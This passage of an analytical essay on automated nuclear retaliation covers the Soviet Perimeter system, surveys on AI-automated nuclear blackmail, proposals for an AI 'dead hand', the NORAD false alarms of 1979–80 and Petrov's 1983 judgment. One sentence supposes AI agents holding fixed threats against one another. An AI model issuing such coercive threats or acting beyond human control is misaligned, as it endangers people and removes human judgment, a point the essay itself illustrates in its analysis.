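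Blair's history of the Cold War supports part of this. He argued that both sides doubted their ability to retaliate so much that they preferred to strike first in a crisis. If so, a leader who trusted the backup would have had less reason to strike first. But Blair wrote that planners also doubted "doomsday machinery", and a leader who does not trust the backup gains no time from it. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) claims more narrowly that waiting for detonations gives "some insurance" against decapitation and against a launch based on incomplete information.

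The backup protects the order to retaliate but not the missiles in silos. A leader who wants to use those missiles before they are destroyed still has reason to fire at 12.20, so the backup helps most when a country has enough submarines and mobile launchers to retaliate without them. Having a backup also does not oblige a country to wait. Russia has kept its backup, and its doctrine still leaves room for launch on warning.

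### Automation as a tool of blackmail

Perimeter was defensive, but Schwartz and Horowitz warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that a government could use the same idea to support aggression. A state might invade a neighbour and announce that a computer will answer any outside intervention with a nuclear strike. Such a threat is hard to believe from a human leader, because carrying it out could lead to the leader's own destruction. That risk would not stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take the risk into account.

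They tested the idea on the British public and on Members of Parliament. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, artificial intelligence launches a weapon automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

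In the first survey, the automated version also stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the next two studies because it might have exaggerated the effect. Each person in the two public surveys read one version, but each MP read both because few MPs took part.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
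| Date and sample | September 2023, 800 people | February 2024, about 1,060 people | October 2024, 117 MPs |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to intervene | Lower: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% without automation | No significant difference | 9 points lower with automation |
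| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The August article puts the public's increase in belief at over 13 points, slightly more than in the first survey. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the main results held without the people who had failed an attention check.

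These effects are modest and not entirely consistent. The public found the automated threat more believable, but support for intervening clearly dropped only in the first survey. The MPs became less willing to intervene without finding the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Support for intervening was still 42 to 47 per cent in the first survey, so many people would have defied either threat.

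The accident result is a problem for the theory. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying is safer than defying it. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk from intervening by about 12 points and the perceived risk of an accident without intervention by about 13. On those figures, holding back reduced the perceived risk no more under an automated system than under Putin's control. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that fear of an accident might persuade people to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and somebody then switches the system off, but not if the system stays on.

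The trigger in the experiment also differs from Perimeter's. It fires on warning data and in response to conventional weapons, while Perimeter's requires nuclear explosions. The surveys therefore offer some evidence about nuclear blackmail but very little about whether automatic retaliation would deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to automate launches and recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection against such threats.

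### An American dead hand?

Two deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), made the best-known proposal for automating American retaliation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving a president less time to respond. They wrote that a submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes to arrive, that a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six, and that stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection until it was too late.

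Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, which they thought would require a radical change to its modernisation plans, including road- and rail-mobile missiles. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast missiles near its adversaries, hoping to frighten them into arms control. They found drawbacks in all three and offered a fourth option, in which the president would choose responses in advance and artificial intelligence would detect an attack, select the matching response and order it.

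Lowther and McGiffin stressed that the system they suggested would go well beyond Perimeter, because "the system itself would determine the response" from its own assessment of the incoming threat. That difference undermines much of their case. Perimeter can reduce the pressure to launch on warning because it waits for detonations. A system that acts on its own assessment of sensor data would automate launch on warning and remove the people who might doubt that assessment. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that artificial intelligence had failed in numerous ways and that nuclear war offers no repeated trials to learn from. They also wrote that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, not any particular solution. But they returned to the subject in March 2024 with "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", published in War on the Rocks.

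O'Brien (2019) disputed the premise in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply by a weapons-of-mass-destruction analyst. Over a long route, a hypersonic glide vehicle flies more slowly than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast are a real danger, but they were during the Cold War too. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, whatever happens to Washington or the silos. On the table's numbers, an attacker who cannot destroy those submarines needs to be very confident before attacking that nobody will use them.

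O'Brien's second objection was that the data could be false or missing. Before a crisis, an adversary has every reason to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting starts, attacks on satellites and communications would cut off some of the information. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that became champion at the board game Go, but a Go program always has complete and accurate information about the board. O'Brien also doubted that computers could handle ambiguity as well as people, a judgment from 2019 that is now much less convincing. Greater intelligence does not solve the problem of lost or falsified data, though it might help a system recognise when it has too little reliable information to act.

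O'Brien recommended cheaper ways to ensure that someone survives to give the order, such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. He also suggested "letters of last resort", written instructions that tell a submarine's captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. These letters make retaliation possible after decapitation, but they leave the final act to a human being, so an attacker could still hope that the captain will refuse.

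### Secrecy, bluffing and false triggers

An automatic retaliation system can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, and Perimeter was not well known. Blair revealed it publicly in 1993, eight years after it entered service. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson later described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Lowther and McGiffin maintain that Washington learned of Perimeter and used its own doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders, but this is hard to reconcile with Woolsey's surprise.

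Secrecy does not affect Yarynich's argument, because the people he wanted to reassure were in Moscow and knew about the system. But it greatly weakens the deterrence argument, because a system cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. The Soviet officials who proposed a fully automatic mode evidently understood this, since their plan included officially notifying the adversary when they turned it on.

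An adversary may doubt a state that announces an automatic retaliation system, because states can also gain by pretending to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz note that no government is likely to prove its claim by handing over the source code. Leaders also dislike giving up control, so others may assume they are bluffing. The claim might seem more credible from a ruler who distrusts his generals or is losing a war, and recent progress in AI makes it technically plausible. The survey respondents did not face this uncertainty, because the scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was on. Real announcements can also provoke a response. LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* reports that in July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, warned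 Donald Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be. Trump soon ordered nuclear submarines to deploy.

Even if the adversary believes the threat, the machine will carry it out on a false alarm just as it would after a real attack. AI agents with fixed threats against one another would run the same risk. Suppose automatic retaliation cut the yearly chance of a real attack from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent, and that an accidental nuclear war would be as bad as a deliberate one. The machine would then be worth having only if it fired by mistake less than once in 500 years on average. Nobody can measure the chance of an attack or of a mistaken launch, but a machine acting on warning data would have to reject, without human help, every signal like the ones that led to threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980.

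A machine that retaliates only after detecting both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact would have far fewer false triggers. Contact can be lost without an attack, as happened when a telephone switch failed in 1961, so almost all the protection against false triggers comes from the explosion sensors. If a single weapon went off by accident during a crisis and communications failed at the same time, both conditions could be met without any attack.

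A way to cancel the launch would reduce this danger, but it would also restore some of the choice the machine was supposed to remove. Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter in which, once the leadership had activated it, the command rockets would fly unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. Under this scheme, hesitation would have started a war, whereas in the American chain it prevents a launch. According to The Insider, the designers abandoned the scheme because they feared nobody would be able to stop the process.

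## NORAD, 1979 and 1980: whether anyone overrode the computers

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live warning display at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The computers automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they would a real warning.

### Under six minutes

Harold Brown described what happened next in a top-secret memo to Carter, which is in the White House file by Odom and colleagues. The staff in Colorado could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began alerting other commands and trying to verify it. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the warning satellites and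 radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch in less than a minute, and NORAD staff began to notice it at about the same time. The conference judged the attack spurious in under six minutes, and nobody thought it necessary to bring in the president.

By then, according to the National Security Archive, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, had left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the Secretary of Defense. Brown acknowledged mistakes and told Carter that officials were already revising the procedures for launching both kinds of aircraft.

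The officers had less evidence that the alarm was false than their successors did in June 1980. The June alarms were easier to expose because the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. The false attack in November came from a scenario written to look realistic, and as Wright points out, it appeared at all four main command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. The best evidence against it was that the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD officers told Senator Hart in December that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Brown's timings support their account.

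### The "wrong tape"

Newspapers reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display.

Recorded test material was certainly involved. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), American diplomats told NATO allies that part of a recorded scenario had gone out in error. But the evidence does not support the idea that a careless technician loaded the wrong reel. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Smith, a US military public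 affairs writer, writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that the testers meant to use an offline backup but ran the scenario on the operational system. This simpler explanation may be right, but Smith is more certain of the cause than Hartinger, who had the investigators' report.

The uncertainty mattered because engineers can't be sure they have fixed a fault they can't reproduce. Despite Brown's assurance that it could not happen again, test data was mistaken for real data twice more within four months, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, the computer at a new radar site on the west coast mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day, during a satellite test, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch wrongly. Staff caught both errors immediately and no forces moved.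 For the satellite test, the organisers had given everyone 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights in the command post and kept a voice line open, so the people watching knew false data might appear.

A separate test computer would have been a better safeguard. NORAD had asked for one before November 1979 but was turned down for lack of funds. The off-site facility set up after the alarm cost $16 million, according to GAO.

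### Disputed claims about November

In 2020 the National Security Archive published more documents under a headline that contradicts Brown. According to the headline, NORAD took eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles to conclude that an "Attack Was Underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but as the time NORAD took to assess that *no* attack was under way.

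The Foundation's version is much more likely, and the headline is probably missing the word "no". That version fits what NORAD's officers told Hart, and it roughly fits Brown's six minutes, since the conference may have reached its judgment shortly before NORAD made a formal statement. If NORAD had decided after eight minutes that the attack was real, the obvious next step would have been a missile attack conference, but Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever convened one.

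The missile counts are easier to reconcile because Brown's figure of more than 200 covers only submarine-launched missiles, while the Archive's 1,400 appears to cover all ballistic missiles.

Accounts also differ over whether nuclear forces went on alert. The Arms Control Association writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) has the same sentence, so it is not separate confirmation. Smith goes further, writing that the command centres notified the president. Brown's memo denied any order to raise the alert of nuclear forces and said that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft. The State Department told the allies the same in a telegram, but Pentagon officials had cleared it, so it is hardly an independent source.

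Brown is the better witness on the bombers because he was writing in secret to a president who could have checked what he said. Later writers may have confused November with June, when bomber crews did start their engines. His memo does not entirely settle what the missile crews did, because a crew might have taken precautions on seeing the warning without being ordered to raise its alert.

### Two missiles, then two hundred

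A 46-cent computer chip caused the June alarms. It first showed signs of trouble on 28 May 1980, when it produced a six-second false warning. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense memo of 7 June that staff had immediately recognised the warning as false.

Hart and Goldwater reconstructed the longer alarm that followed. At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more (200, according to the Archive). SAC telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, as his instructions then required. Then the display cleared, and the crews were told to shut down the engines but stay on board. Shortly afterwards SAC's screens showed land-based missiles, and some time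 later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones.

NORAD's staff could not see any of this when SAC called about incoming missiles. The chip was in a communications device that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. The analysis and the screens in Colorado were correct. The error entered afterwards, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

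All four command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also triggers precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position when the senior watch officer at the Pentagon ordered it to hold, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

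On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and at 3.38 p.m. false missiles reappeared on the displays. SAC's crews started their engines again, three days after the same kind of display had proved false. GAO lists this alarm among the threat assessment conferences, probably by mistake. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo that Odom wrote that day, places the alarm below that level and adds that the president's command post did not move.

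Even then, the diagnosis was not entirely certain. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. But according to an appendix to Hart and Goldwater's report, engineers from NORAD and Ford Aerospace, a contractor, worked together and concluded that the chip had caused the June alarms.

Several of the changes that followed gave people more information. NORAD's command post got a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. The three main command centres kept a secure telephone line open so that officers could correct a false display by voice. Other changes gave NORAD's commander more control. He had to release every outgoing warning, and forces were to take only basic precautions until he had determined that the country was under attack.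 This protects against false warnings generated by a computer, but it could also delay a real one. The direct feeds from the satellites and the main coastal radars reduce that risk because they do not depend on him.

### The 3 a.m. call

Robert Gates, who worked on the National Security Council staff and later became Secretary of Defense, retold an account of one alarm that he had heard from Brzezinski. In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again, in the third call of the night, with the news that no other warning system showed a launch.

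The National Security Archive and Global Issues date the call to November 1979. The Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980 but attributes it to the cause of the November false alarm.

| Detail in Gates's account | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Call at 3 a.m. | Alarm during the morning | Alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. |
| 250 missiles, then 2,200 | More than 200 submarine-launched missiles; 1,400 missiles in all | 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
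| SAC getting its planes ready | No nuclear-armed aircraft activated | Bomber crews started engines |
| Time for three calls | Judged false in under six minutes | Lasted about 30 minutes |
| Exercise tapes as the cause | Recorded test scenario | Failed chip |

NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), which summarises a newspaper report, gives the time of the November alarm, and Brown gives the length of the June alarm. June fits better on every point except the cause and perhaps the first missile count. The figure of 2,200 also contains only 2s and zeros, as expected from a chip that turned zeros into 2s. Odom was certainly involved that night, because the Archive's 2020 release quotes him as saying that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie". Most likely, Brzezinski or Gates remembered the June call and attached the better-known cause from November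 to it.

June does not fit perfectly, though. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts had already decided that the data were false by the time the threat assessment conference met. Odom could have passed on a rising count only if he had heard about the alarm earlier or if their judgment was slow to reach him. Neither the Hart and Goldwater report nor the White House fact sheet mentions a call to Brzezinski.

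If the story is roughly true, Brzezinski, the president's closest security adviser, believed for some minutes that the attack was real, while the officers nearest to the data did not. He used his discretion sensibly by waiting for confirmation, but he was about to stop waiting when Odom told him what the other sensors showed.

### Real objects on the radar

In June nobody had to decide what a sensor had seen, because the sensors had seen nothing. Two other alarms were harder to judge.

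At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command post put Odom on a conference call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three west coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer was supposed to convene a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered doing so but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater later identified the object as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

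In this case someone did depart from procedure, based on a judgment about the evidence. The radar had reported a track with high confidence, and it had detected a real object, but the object was a piece of falling space debris. The same thing had happened with another radar a few weeks earlier. "High confidence" meant that the equipment was working and had found an object, and the officer had to decide whether that object was a weapon.

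The stakes were lower than they might seem. The conference would have put senior officials on the telephone, but Odom thought their data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision. The officer could also let the time of impact pass, because the warning was of one missile heading for the sea. If 200 missiles had been heading for silos, waiting would have meant giving up launch on warning. Even so, Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

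The other alarm began with real missiles, which the Soviet Union fired from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, on the evening of 14 March 1980 as part of its troop training. The launches were not unusual, but one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) recorded that SAC changed its readiness at 9.30 p.m., two minutes before the conference began, and that the president's airborne command post started to roll. Five minutes later the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory, and the conference closed.

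Cross-checking satellites against radar could not have settled this alarm, because both can correctly detect a missile that threatens nobody. The officers had to judge where the missile was going, and its impact finally settled the question. Odom thought they might have avoided the conference, but that calling it was prudent.

### Brezhnev's protest

Leonid Brezhnev raised the November false alarm with Carter in a message that the Soviet ambassador delivered on 13 November and Vance, the US Secretary of State, passed on (Vance, 1979). Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that such errors must be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

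Brezhnev was particularly worried by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had been told, which to him meant that the world could come to the edge of catastrophe without the president's knowledge. American officials had offered the same fact as reassurance, telling reporters that the alarm had not seemed urgent enough to justify notifying the country's leaders. The Pentagon took this to show that the lower levels had filtered out a false warning. Brezhnev also refused to blame everything on a computer, since people had made the decisions that followed, and Brown used almost the same point to defend the system.

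Carter's advisers disagreed about whether the message was sincere. Odom (1979), in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed it as the start of a propaganda campaign, a few weeks before NATO was due to decide on new nuclear missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, thought it unreasonable to look for hidden motives. In a memo released by the State Department (1979), he asked whether Washington would not be concerned about a similar Soviet false alert. The harder line prevailed, and the American reply of 4 December called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". The Soviets answered that their concern had been "profound and natural".

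After the June alarms, reporters asked a US defence official whether a false warning could set off a chain reaction. If Soviet duty officers saw American forces going on alert, they might raise their own alert, and the Americans might take that as confirmation of the original false warning. The official did not rule this out, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

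Nothing suggests that a chain reaction began in 1979 or 1980. Brezhnev wrote that he had learned of the November alarm from "reports", and the National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything before the newspapers did. The two governments could communicate about such incidents under a protocol on NUCFLASH messages, which they had signed in 1976 and apparently kept secret. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published it. But worrying about a chain reaction is reasonable, because disbelieving a warning does not immediately reverse the precautions it has set off. On 3 June the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after the alarm was over, and an outside observer could have seen them without knowing it had ended.

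### What the people added

In the November and June alarms, no satellite or radar reported an attack. The computers still displayed one, because no program compared the display with the sensor data and rejected it when the two did not match. People made that comparison. They also knew that the sensors were working, so the lack of detections was evidence against an attack. This work was necessary, but much of it was simple enough to automate. After June, NORAD added programs that followed each message through the system and checked that the output matched the input.

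Officers also limited the response. They told bomber crews to shut down their engines, kept the president's aircraft on the runway in June, and saw no need for a missile attack conference. They used their discretion in all of these decisions, though most followed procedure. The strongest example of an override is an officer's decision in October 1979 not to call the NUCFLASH conference, which went against a rule about whom to telephone.

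Hart and Goldwater accepted that the officers could reject false warnings, but wondered whether they could also have recognised a real attack that arrived just after a burst of stray data. After the command posts had decided that the June warning was false, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for its source. A false warning during a real Soviet launch would have been at least as dangerous. If the November scenario had appeared on the evening of 14 March, the officers would have checked the sensors for reassurance that it was false and found real Soviet missiles in flight.

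## Petrov, 1983: whether one officer's judgment prevented a launch

In November 1979 and June 1980, American officers could tell that the attack warnings were false by checking the sensors, which had detected nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite sensor itself produced the false report. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had only a few minutes and little else to check it against.

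Petrov, who was 44, worked at Serpukhov-15, a secret centre south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellite system. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, spent most of his time improving Oko's software, and took shifts in the control room to stay familiar with the system. The military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

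### Five launches in a few minutes

The fullest account of the night is in *The Dead Hand*, a book by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov. Podvig, writing for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, calls it the best description of the incident and sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. But Petrov was recalling events that had stayed secret until the 1990s.

Petrov's twelve-hour shift began at seven in the evening. The satellite then watching the American missile fields was sending the computer more than thirty objects to examine, instead of the usual fifteen or twenty. The computer compared each object with the known characteristics of a rocket flare and discarded any that did not match.

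At 12.15 a.m. a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". On the wall map, a light came on at an American missile base. The computer rated the report as highly reliable. This had never happened before, and the operators jumped out of their seats. Petrov ordered them back to their consoles to check the satellite and the computer, but a full check would take ten minutes. Specialists watching through the satellite's optical telescope saw no missile. When Petrov telephoned the headquarters that oversaw the whole early-warning system and told the duty officer that the alarm was false, the officer did not ask him why.

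Petrov was still on the line about two minutes later when the computer reported a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth. The panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and the system automatically sent a signal to higher levels of the military. Petrov repeated that the alarm was false. In the BBC's thirtieth-anniversary interview, *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that 23 minutes passed before he realised nothing had happened.

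In many retellings, Petrov keeps the alarm to himself. The introduction to the BBC article says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but the article later describes him calling army headquarters to report a malfunction. Both statements can be true if he disclosed the alarm but refused to confirm an attack.

### How sunlight looked like missiles

In *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), Forden, Podvig and Postol worked out the probable cause of the 1983 false alarm from the positions of the satellite, the missile base and the sun.

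The designers of Oko had tried to keep reflected sunlight out of the sensors. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. The sensors probably detected only infrared wavelengths that hot water vapour and carbon dioxide emit strongly in missile exhaust. The same gases absorb those wavelengths in the cold lower atmosphere. At that shallow angle, sunlight reflected from most clouds had to pass through a lot of this air, so little of it reached the satellites at those wavelengths.

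On 26 September the satellite Cosmos 1382 was almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. When the siren sounded, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have led to the sun. Any clouds high above Malmstrom would have been above much of the air that absorbs sunlight. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox these could have reflected it straight into the sensor, like mirrors. As different clouds began to reflect the light, the computer counted more launches.

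Forden and his co-authors call the cloud explanation a guess, but later events fit it. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different kind of orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle, because the sun could not produce a reflection at both angles at once. The explanation also supports a September date for the alarm, since the alignment it requires occurs near the equinox. Podvig notes that one semi-official history gives July, which he thinks may be an error.

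It also casts doubt on the claim in GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) that Petrov checked other satellites and that their data seemed to confirm the strike. Another satellite, viewing Montana from elsewhere in its orbit, would be unlikely to pick up the same reflections at the same moment.

If one alignment with the sun caused all five reports, the last four added very little evidence of an attack. The same problem affected the computer's internal checks, 28 or 29 of which a target had to pass, Petrov told the BBC. Checks on a single infrared signal can show that it closely resembles a missile's exhaust, but a bright reflection may produce a similar signal. The rating of "high reliability" therefore did not mean that an attack was highly likely.

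### What Petrov had to go on

Petrov most often cited the number of missiles. He had been trained to expect a massive American attack, so five missiles made no sense as the start of a war. A written rule could easily have included this reasoning, and Soviet procedure already made a similar distinction. According to Podvig, the warning system labelled alarms by threat level, such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch".

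The officers above Petrov had the same expectation. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) explains that the system's main task was to detect a massive attack. Soviet commanders were apparently confident that they would have enough weapons left to retaliate after a small attack. But a rule telling officers to dismiss warnings of small attacks would have been risky, because a few accurate missiles aimed at Moscow could have killed the leadership.

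The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. A missile launched from Montana at 12.15 would have landed at around 12.45. Soviet radars could detect it only in the last seven to fifteen minutes of its flight, depending on the account, so no earlier than about 12.30. Petrov called the alarm false well before then, when the radars would have shown nothing even during a real attack. A rule requiring officers to wait for the radars would probably have exposed the error, but it would also have used up most of the extra warning time the satellites were meant to provide.

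The telescope gave Petrov better evidence, because its operators could look for a missile immediately and in visible light. They saw nothing, although their images were dim and the missile fields were passing from daylight into dusk. Petrov says in the BBC interview that "satellite radar operators", probably these same observers, had registered no missiles. However, they were only a support service, and the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts.

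Petrov also distrusted the equipment. He had worked on its faults for years, and only seven of the first thirteen test satellites had lasted more than a hundred days. A rule could have required officers to treat a new system's alarms with caution for a trial period. But the military had declared Oko ready, and adopting such a rule would have meant admitting that it was not. Petrov even found it suspicious that the alarm had passed every check so cleanly. That suspicion would be very hard to turn into a rule, because the checks would serve no purpose if passing them all were a reason to doubt an alarm.

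None of this made Petrov certain. He later put the odds at 50–50, and in 2016 he insisted he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic. He also said he had told himself he would not be the cause of a third world war, which is a judgment about which mistake would be worse, not evidence about whether missiles were on their way. If he had dismissed a real attack, the radars would have detected the missiles within about half an hour of launch, and some Soviet forces would still have survived to retaliate. If he had confirmed a false alarm, he might have helped to start a war. A rule could require officers to call an alarm false when in doubt, but it would make the warning system less useful in a real attack.

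Petrov believed that another officer would have raised the alarm. He said he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He may be right, but none of them faced the same alarm. They had presumably heard the same briefings about a massive attack, but were less likely to share his knowledge of the software.

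### Podvig's objection

Podvig's case against the idea that Petrov prevented a nuclear war follows the alarm up the chain of command.

He starts from the claim that the alarm did not need Petrov to reach higher command posts, because the computer sent it automatically once it had classified a signal as a launch, especially if there was more than one launch. In 2000, Podvig and his co-authors wrote more cautiously that automatic transmission was possible, because Petrov's later account suggested that the General Staff was calling him for information. Hoffman describes an automatic signal after the additional reported launches. If both accounts are right, Petrov might have been able to hold back the first report but not the later ones.

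At least three levels of command stood above the centre that ran the satellites, with the General Staff at the top. Podvig says it is "certain" that someone at one of these levels would have recognised the alarm as false, but that seems too strong. The higher posts could check the alarm against radar data, but not immediately. Until then they depended on the same satellite data and on Petrov, who knew more than most about how far to trust it. If he had confirmed the attack, everyone above him would have had less reason to doubt it. However, passing the alarm through the extra levels took time, which brought them closer to the point when the radars should have detected any real missiles.

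Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, the leadership would still have had to enable a launch, because in peacetime the Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig describes the procedure. The duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call on a dedicated secure network, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would issue the preliminary command from portable terminals called "nuclear suitcases".

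The preliminary command opened the channels through which a launch order could travel. It also gave a reserve command post conditional authority to launch, which Perimeter depended on. Podvig thinks the leaders would not have needed overwhelming evidence to issue the command, because it did not launch anything. That weakens the case that Petrov prevented a war but makes it more plausible that he prevented a preliminary command.

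Finally, Podvig argues that the leaders would then have waited for nuclear detonations. His best evidence comes from Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov wrote notes in a copy of Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces published translations of two. According to one, the order for what the Soviets called launch under attack could be issued "only after first nuclear explosions" on the territory of the country under attack. Khromov also told Podvig that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single detonation, if they thought it was an accident. No missiles were in the air on 26 September, so no detonation would have come.

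Geography gave Soviet planners a reason to wait until after an attack to retaliate. American radars in places such as Greenland could detect missiles early, but the Soviet Union had no comparable forward bases. Its radar network had gaps to the north and north-west, and its satellites could not see launches from submarine patrol areas. Planners could not count on having time to decide before the first warheads landed, so they prepared to lose much of the force and retaliate with the rest. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

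In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union also began an expensive programme to harden its missiles so that they could take off while nuclear weapons were exploding nearby. The new version of its heaviest missile had a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. The expense makes more sense if Soviet leaders expected to launch after the first explosions, although the hardening would also have helped if they had planned to launch earlier but were too slow.

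### A frightened leadership

Khromov's notes describe the procedure, but not how people would have followed it when frightened. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA monograph, reports that Soviet intelligence began a programme called RYAN in 1981 to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. By September 1983 the Soviet leader was Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB with kidney failure. Earlier that month, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

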